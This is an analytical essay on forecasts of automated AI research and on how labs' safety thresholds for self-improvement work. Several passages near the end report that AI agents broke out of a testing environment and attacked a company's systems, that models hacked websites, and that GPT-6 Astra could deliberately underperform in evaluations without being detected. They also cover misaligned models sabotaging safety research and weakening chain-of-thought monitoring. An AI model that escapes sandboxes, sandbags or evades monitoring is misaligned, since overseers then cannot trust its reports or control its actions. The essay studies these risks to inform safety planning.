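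Greenblatt's forecast relies on what agents did and hardly at all on how fast people felt they were working. If it is wrong, the likely reason is that success on software tasks with checkable results is weaker evidence about the rest of research than Greenblatt supposed. Greenblatt allowed for that risk, and even after the revision put the chance of full automation by 2028 below 50%.

### The November forecast

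In November the AI Futures Project began using different evidence and shifted its emphasis to Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues thought this would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They tried several methods, but their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

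| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The method most exposed to bias among lab staff gives the latest date. In the third row, employees' reports about their own productivity also make the date later. If the forecasters accept these reports, the forecast is December 2027. If they instead assume that automation made no meaningful difference a year earlier, the forecast is July, because the whole speedup must then have happened within twelve months.

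METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate also relied partly on employees' impressions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team also examined staff surveys, data on computing power and staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models.

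That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR attributed 80% of a doubling to AI, which on a multiplicative scale is 2 to the power of 0.8, the forecasters' figure of 1.7. With an acceleration of 1.4 and the same share for AI, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the forecast still depends partly on the kind of work where AI does best.

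*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people updated too quickly. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but labs also use compute to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that a lab has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

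In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research speed when research labour and computing power grow by the same factor. Applying that share to the 80% METR attributed to AI leaves 44%, and an AI speedup of about 1.4 times. The objection matters most for forecasts, because a lab can copy software freely but has to buy more chips.

Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought people should have made a large part of the update months earlier by believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that full automation was closer, but weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling of speed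 without an obvious shortage of computing power counts against the most severe versions of the compute bottleneck argument, but a shortage could still begin to matter later.

The November estimate can be used to check whether Kokotajlo discounted the staff's reports too heavily in August. At the growth rate he chose, his uplift of 2 would have reached 2.5 by November. Under Greenblatt's central assumptions, METR's assessment implies a researcher uplift of about 3.7, and coding uplift should be higher still. If so, Kokotajlo corrected too much for employees' optimism. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 or Tadepalli's account of the chips is right, the implied researcher uplift is only about 2, and Kokotajlo's discount looks reasonable.

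## Who makes the forecasts, and how accurate they have been

Forecasters' existing beliefs about AI influenced where they chose to work and whether they spoke in public, so the people whose forecasts shape this debate are not a random sample of those who understand AI. This selection could make the dates in the best-known forecasts systematically too early, even if everyone at the labs judged coding agents perfectly. It could also make the dates forecast by people who stayed in universities too late.

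### Who joins the labs

Recruitment alone can create a large difference of opinion between lab staff and other researchers, even if nobody learns anything new or changes their mind. Suppose half of 100 AI researchers expect automated AI research by 2030. If 30 of those 50 join frontier labs and only 10 of the other 50 do, 75% of lab staff will expect it by 2030, compared with 33% of the researchers who work elsewhere.

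*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left them, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could overcome.

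The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who had already thought hard about self-improving AI were therefore more likely to be in the study, so it is unwise to generalise from the finding that 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This selection may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups, because academics who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than most academics do. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

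Seventeen participants expected AI to get good at programming first and then gradually take over research. One lab researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". This view is evidently not limited to people who work at labs, since the study included only eleven current and former lab researchers, so at least six of the seventeen came from elsewhere. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and they often expected the latter to be harder to automate.

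*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that participants gave for the split: people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the labs, lab staff have seen progress exceed expectations, and companies that answer to investors have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not tell whether lab researchers had expected rapid progress before they were hired.

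The four former lab researchers had seen the same progress but no longer worked for the companies, so their views might have helped distinguish the effect of private knowledge from that of selection or incentives. Their views were mixed, which slightly favors selection or incentives. But people may leave a lab because they disagree with it, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

Academics also face pressures. A professor in the study called scepticism part of academic culture, and another academic said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. If so, academics who expect rapid progress may keep quiet or leave, and the average academic forecast is no more neutral than the average lab forecast.

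### Who gets heard

Extreme forecasts in both directions get more publicity. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had reached their deadlines by early September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four gave dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

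Five predictions is a small sample, and scoring them by strict deadlines counts a claim that comes true a few months late the same as one that is off by decades. Still, the predictions that make headlines are a poor basis for judging what AI researchers as a whole believe.

Famous sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier.

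Events where forecasters meet may also overrepresent some views. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that many attendees at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, expected human-level AI soon, and that people who think AI is practically useless were less well represented. Someone who discusses forecasts mainly at such events will hear early forecasts repeatedly and may mistake them for independent opinions.

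### Software and money

Many forecasters write software, so they use AI daily in one of the fields where it is strongest. This should push their forecasts earlier. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how this mistake can happen. When companies trained models to follow instructions, the skill carried over to almost everything users asked for, so people were inclined to expect reasoning training to generalise as widely. During 2025 the new models became much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event.

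Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 cover several fields, and the results show how a forecaster's impression of AI progress could depend on which field they follow. Cotra chose two milestones in each of five areas, one that AI had about an 80% chance of reaching by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, scored the predictions in August. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

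Financial incentives should push public forecasts in the same direction. Many lab employees own shares in their companies, which raise capital on the promise of much more powerful AI. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues said the labs needed to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations was key to this. But the researchers' list of questions includes none about share ownership, so the interviews can't show whether employees with more to gain expect faster progress.

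Some evidence suggests that lab staff mean what they say. Lab researchers still described a clear path to automated research when Field and colleagues promised them anonymity. Field also reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The warning might attract investors, but a slowdown could cost the signatories a lot of money.

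Concern about the pace extends beyond the signatories. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

None of this rules out a financial bias. Calling for an international agreement costs a company nothing until governments act. People can also sincerely believe something partly because it would make them rich, and anonymity does not remove that bias.

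### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Surveys of people with different jobs and incentives can show whether the labs' expectations are unusual. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of three groups: experts, including computer scientists and economists; superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments; and the general public. The table gives results from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The first two rows show median forecasts for software tasks in METR's test.

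| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First eight-hour time horizon at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Rise since summer 2025 in AI's expected impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Within three weeks, AI had passed the public's year-end forecast and come within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

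The superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey of the same panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, had found that experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. Public evidence seems to have been enough to change the superforecasters' minds, since they earn their status largely on geopolitical questions and are unlikely to have been persuaded by using coding agents at a lab.

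Both groups nevertheless expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than the labs do. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

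The experts expected AI to do a day's software work reliably by 2030, then take another 20 years to do nearly all office work, so they clearly don't regard coding as a sign that everything else will follow soon. They may be right about that, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to doubt their dates. It cites a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the forecast is made. The panel's medians, 24 and 21 years away, both fall within that range.

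Experts and superforecasters usually differ little in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the short-term predictions from a large tournament about threats to humanity. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Neither experts nor superforecasters beat simple algorithms.

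### Eighteen months of results

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were generally the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

The table gives some of Todd's examples. The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

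| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
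| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on the first two measures, but still far too little. On FrontierMath, Todd had not expected a score above 90% until about 2030. The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, who were asked about unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of those seven, 28 years before the survey's median date, although formal validation could take several years.

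Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so Todd often guessed about halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. Todd had also not fully appreciated that when AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

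If experience of automated coding had badly distorted company leaders' judgement, their forecasts should have been far too early. Todd found that events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. That error is small compared with the mathematics forecast, which was apparently 28 years too late. An outsider would have done better to believe the leaders than the superforecasters.

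The implications for longer forecasts are less clear. Something leaders expect in three years will take three to four years if their dates slip by up to a year regardless of distance, but three to nine if everything takes up to three times as long as they say. Todd's rule fits both patterns, and the difference between them matters greatly for safety planning.

*AI 2027* made detailed predictions covering several years, which provide some evidence for a smaller stretch in timelines. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, which would turn three years into roughly three and a half to four. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% in February when they averaged by category and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. They thought the lower range was the better indicator.

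Nobody has scored the labs' ordinary researchers and engineers in this way, though they work with coding agents most. One lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues did give a forecast that can be checked. In late summer 2025, this researcher was planning on the assumption that time horizons would double every four months, and thought that reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings, which implies a date around spring 2027. By June 2026, METR had already found a time horizon of at least 16 hours, less than one and a half doublings short of 40, so the forecast was probably too slow. This is only one person's forecast, but the alleged bias would be expected to make forecasts too fast.

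People outside the labs have mostly underestimated what AI can do and how much customers will pay for it, but forecasters who expected slower progress were right about some things. Most of them agreed with Todd that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and so far it has not. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

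### Outsiders who changed their minds

Several forecasters outside the labs have written that their forecasts were too low. In mid-January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

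Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expected faster progress than Cotra, had said this seemed a bit high. After the February result, Cotra thought 10% was about right but did not raise it, because research seemed to require judgement and creativity that AI still lacked. By August, AI was reaching Cotra's milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Cotra still did not think this automatically justified raising the odds of the larger changes, because the milestones had to be easy to specify and AI does disproportionately well on such tasks.

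Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) concluded that they were close, and gave AI's success on open mathematics problems as one reason for the change. At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, so forecasters outside the AI labs can have financial interests too.

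These admissions are more credible than predictions from people who have always expected rapid progress, because the writers had to say they were wrong. But they are a selected group, since forecasters who were about right, or who predicted progress embarrassingly early, have less reason to write a post about it.

### Why good scores may not carry over

Optimists may have forecast well after 2024 because AI happened to progress faster than experts expected in that period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an earlier survey, from 2016, in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. They were too early on six and too late on six. Experts therefore don't consistently underestimate AI progress, and someone who always predicted faster progress than they did would not have had the advantage optimists had after 2024.

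The recent results are also less independent than they look. If Todd's explanation is right, many of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue. Anyone who expected it to continue would have been closer on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, so being closer on all three is more like one correct forecast than three. The tests can also be noisy. Shortly after the late 2025 survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. But as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out, that set had only 15 problems, so the score represented five correct answers.

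Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the best evidence on whether short-term accuracy supports early dates for advanced AI. It covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group was far from a random sample, but its median forecasts were good.

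| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

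Of these, they overestimated only the test of everyday software engineering. This is the error we would expect from people impressed by coding agents, but it was small and may have been due to chance.

Epoch also compared those who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore little help in deciding which group to believe about the following decade. People can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean, which Epoch describes as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

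The company leaders were right that AI would soon write most of their code and solve very hard problems, and nearly right about when. But no forecast about whether AI can run a lab's research has yet come true or failed. Epoch points out that even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure the automation of AI research, consists mainly of clean tasks with quick feedback, unlike real AI research.

Forecasters could test this disputed step more directly. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. Such questions separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what would follow, which a single forecast date combines. Lab staff could answer the same questions, and later measurements would show which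 group had been closer.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the only measurement of that kind so far, and well-informed outsiders underestimated the result there too. If METR repeats the assessment at Anthropic or does the same at other labs, employees and outsiders could record their predictions beforehand.

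## How an error would affect safety thresholds and priorities

Labs use estimates of their own speedup in safety rules as well as forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties stronger safeguards to levels of AI ability, and each has at least one level for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. An error in these rules could affect more than one company. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

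### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI, according to the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The current or expected rate of progress must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it kept up over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

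Progress compounds, so doubling its pace more than doubles a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a lab normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would fit two such years into one and gain 81-fold. The AI Futures Project estimates that in October AI alone was raising Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times normal. At that pace, the lab in the example would gain about 42-fold in a year.

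In the February version of the policy, this rule described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) specified in April that it meant the pace of progress, and said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. Under the productivity reading, the company would have had trouble arguing that it was below the threshold, because in March its researchers had reported a fourfold gain in output. Kwa estimates that doubling the pace of research requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

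OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a danger, with a High level and a Critical level above it. One test for Critical is that new generations of models arrive five times as fast for several months, according to the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which argues that this threshold is far too late. At that speed, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate in seven months, before OpenAI had to act. By the formula behind Kwa's estimate, a fivefold speedup would require a researcher uplift of almost 19.

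The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months count as "several". It proposes that OpenAI instead stop when METR finds a 50% time horizon of two months, with an independent body making the judgement. This rule would be clearer, but nobody could apply it yet because METR's tests could not measure much beyond 16 hours in the spring. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will pass two months of working time around autumn 2027.

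Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two relevant levels and gives no number for either. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to develop AI and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and models might be able to do one team's work years before they can do every team's.

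| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Pace of progress doubles, in large part because of automation, or AI can replace all research staff | More internal monitoring, security research and outside review |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Five times the normal pace for several months | Pause in development until better controls exist |
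| Google, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security, plus a safety case before external or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | AI can do the work of "any team" that improves AI | The same, with security at a level Google wants the whole field to adopt |

Google says it may use its own progress in automating AI research as evidence in its safety assessment because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into this than it does. For most other dangerous abilities, it has to allow a margin for error, because outsiders might try harder to bring them out of a model than Google does in testing. Relying on its own progress is reasonable, but it means that a mistaken impression of Google's speedup could go straight into the assessment.

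Crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder consequences now than under the company's original policy, which committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now says it can't meet the strictest standards alone, because the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It has also started some of the security research planned for this threshold, so deciding late that a model has crossed it would delay only some of the safeguards.

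Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and heavily redacts the public version. If the company wrongly concludes that no model has crossed it, the policy does not require the review that might expose the mistake. This gap matters more if the company is biased. So far, Anthropic has gone beyond this requirement by letting METR review its reasoning, with access to some non-public material.

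### How Anthropic has applied its rule

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to deal with a possible bias, because the safeguard no longer depends on judging whether a model has crossed the threshold.

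Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR thought the staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating an important field.

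METR's second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), is based on the report as Anthropic expected to revise it. METR dropped its complaint about presentation but kept its objections to the analysis. It wanted a larger survey with finer gradations in the answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic had already made its next judgement when that review came out. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic has not published the method behind this estimate.

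In the staff survey, correcting for bias could change whether the threshold is met. By Kwa's conversion, the fourfold gain that researchers reported would make research 2.1 times as fast, which is above the threshold. If they overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the real gain was 2.7-fold and research was only 1.7 times as fast, which is below it. Both speeds would be lower for AI progress as a whole. Correcting a forecast for overestimation can therefore delay a safeguard.

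In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It rated the risk from automated research as "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Once a test has saturated, the company has to rely more on its staff's impressions, so any bias in those impressions matters more.

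The report also describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding and for generating training data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company considers it a "noticeable improvement" for internal work, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview was. The size of the improvement varies by measure. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a broad index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. The replacement test may be noisy, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the earlier Mythos Preview.

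METR was less sure than Anthropic that the July models were below the threshold for automated research, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but that AI was not responsible for all of the acceleration. Under a strict reading of "AI-attributable doubling", this puts Anthropic just below the threshold. The July policy requires only that the pace has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, which would put Anthropic roughly at the threshold. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the difference the wording makes.

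METR's view of the July models conflicts with Anthropic's August judgement that the threshold had not been met. The November estimate is weaker evidence against that judgement because it describes the company in October, about three months after the period the August report covered. If Anthropic was wrong in August, it underestimated its speedup, which complicates the charge that labs exaggerate. Labs have judged the speedup to be modest when applying their own safety rules. OpenAI likewise found in August that its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models did not reach even the High level for self-improvement, a few weeks before it announced it had an automated research intern.

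Bias in these judgements could run towards reassurance, because a lab that finds it has crossed a threshold has to accept costs and scrutiny that it would otherwise avoid. METR's evidence that developers overestimate their productivity gains from AI also gives a lab a respectable reason to discount high estimates from its staff. Mowshowitz expects labs to take the purpose of their thresholds seriously but not the exact terms. If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he thinks a lab would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects a lab to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that was technically below the threshold, so this flexibility could make a lab either less or more cautious.

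### If a lab expects automation too soon

A lab that overestimates how close automated research is will prefer safety work that produces results quickly. It may then spend years patching one model after another without starting the longer-term research it had time for. Some of the loss would be hard to reverse, because people who leave a field or never enter it are not available when the lab changes its mind.

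The lab may also put self-improvement ahead of other dangers, such as criminals using AI to make weapons. Anthropic argues, with good reason, that self-improvement deserves special attention because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. But some of the serious problems of 2026 arose in other areas. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it rated the model Critical for its ability to break into computer systems. In August, as rud.is reports, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, which led it to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risks. There is no sign that a preoccupation with self-improvement caused the gap. Still, a lab needs to keep some staff checking its safeguards against misuse, whether or not automated research is close.

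Another risk is that labs will rely on AI to do safety research. If a lab expects AI to be better than people at it within a year or two, it has little reason to start on the hardest problems now. AI has done well on safety problems with a clear score, such as the one in Anthropic's supervision experiment, but people had to choose those problems. A lab that took these results as proof that AI could take over safety research would be making the same kind of inference as one that judges AI's research ability by its coding ability, with more at stake.

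Safety research also has a problem that most other research doesn't, because the AI doing the work may be the thing under investigation. The August Risk Report includes eight ways in which a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. In two of them, the model undermines safety research, either by doing slightly worse work on every project or by targeting particular ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor and saw this evasion mainly when testers told the model to try it. But a lab that hands safety research to a model has to know that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, and Astra's ability to do so undetected makes that harder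 to establish.

Belief in early automation can even become a reason to go faster. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki sees the need to build defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument also depends on smarter models becoming good at defensive research before they become dangerous. Otherwise, a lab that hurries will bring the danger forward without getting the defence. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

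### If a lab expects automation too late

If a lab underestimates automation, its safeguards will be late, and some of them are slow to build. Google recommends its strictest security level for models that can automate research, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly develop far more capable ones. That level may include isolating the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and strengthening data centre security, which a lab cannot do within a week of noticing that it has crossed the threshold.

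Faster progress also makes each delay matter more. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the company's pace of progress has doubled, it now makes a year's progress at the old rate in six months. It must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but that only helps if it recognises the change.

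OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity shows how safeguards can come late. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack appeared to show OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It then determined that the model Astra might reach the Critical level, added encryption and closer monitoring, and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

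The formal finding thus came after a real attack. Hacking is a different ability from automated research, and OpenAI did act once it recognised the problem. But hacking is much easier to test for than a research speedup, because a model either breaks into a system or fails to. A lab might take far longer to agree that its own research had doubled in speed.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Mowshowitz, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. For the research-automation threshold, Anthropic plans, among other measures, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. Such a system might have caught the incidents sooner, so introducing it late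 could also delay the discovery of problems unrelated to self-improvement.

Existing safeguards may weaken in the meantime. Labs watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", and that he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A lab that expects to have five years to replace this method, but has only one year, may have no reliable replacement in time.

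### A hypothetical budget

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two errors. A lab has 100 safety researchers. It can assign them to quick projects, such as better monitoring, or to slow ones that take five years, such as a new training method that makes models safer. Automated research will arrive either early, before any slow project can finish, or late.

If it arrives early, the loss is 300 times the square of the share of staff on slow projects. If it arrives late, the loss is 100 times the square of the share on quick projects. The squares mean that each additional person missing from the work that turns out to matter costs more than the one before. Being unprepared for early automation is three times as bad as being unprepared for late automation. If p is the probability that automation arrives early, the lab minimises its expected loss by assigning to quick projects a share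 of

3p / (3p + (1 − p))

If p is 10%, that is 25 people, and if p is 50%, it is 75.

| Staff on quick projects | Expected loss if p is 10% | Expected loss if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.5 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 75 | 52.5 | 37.5 |

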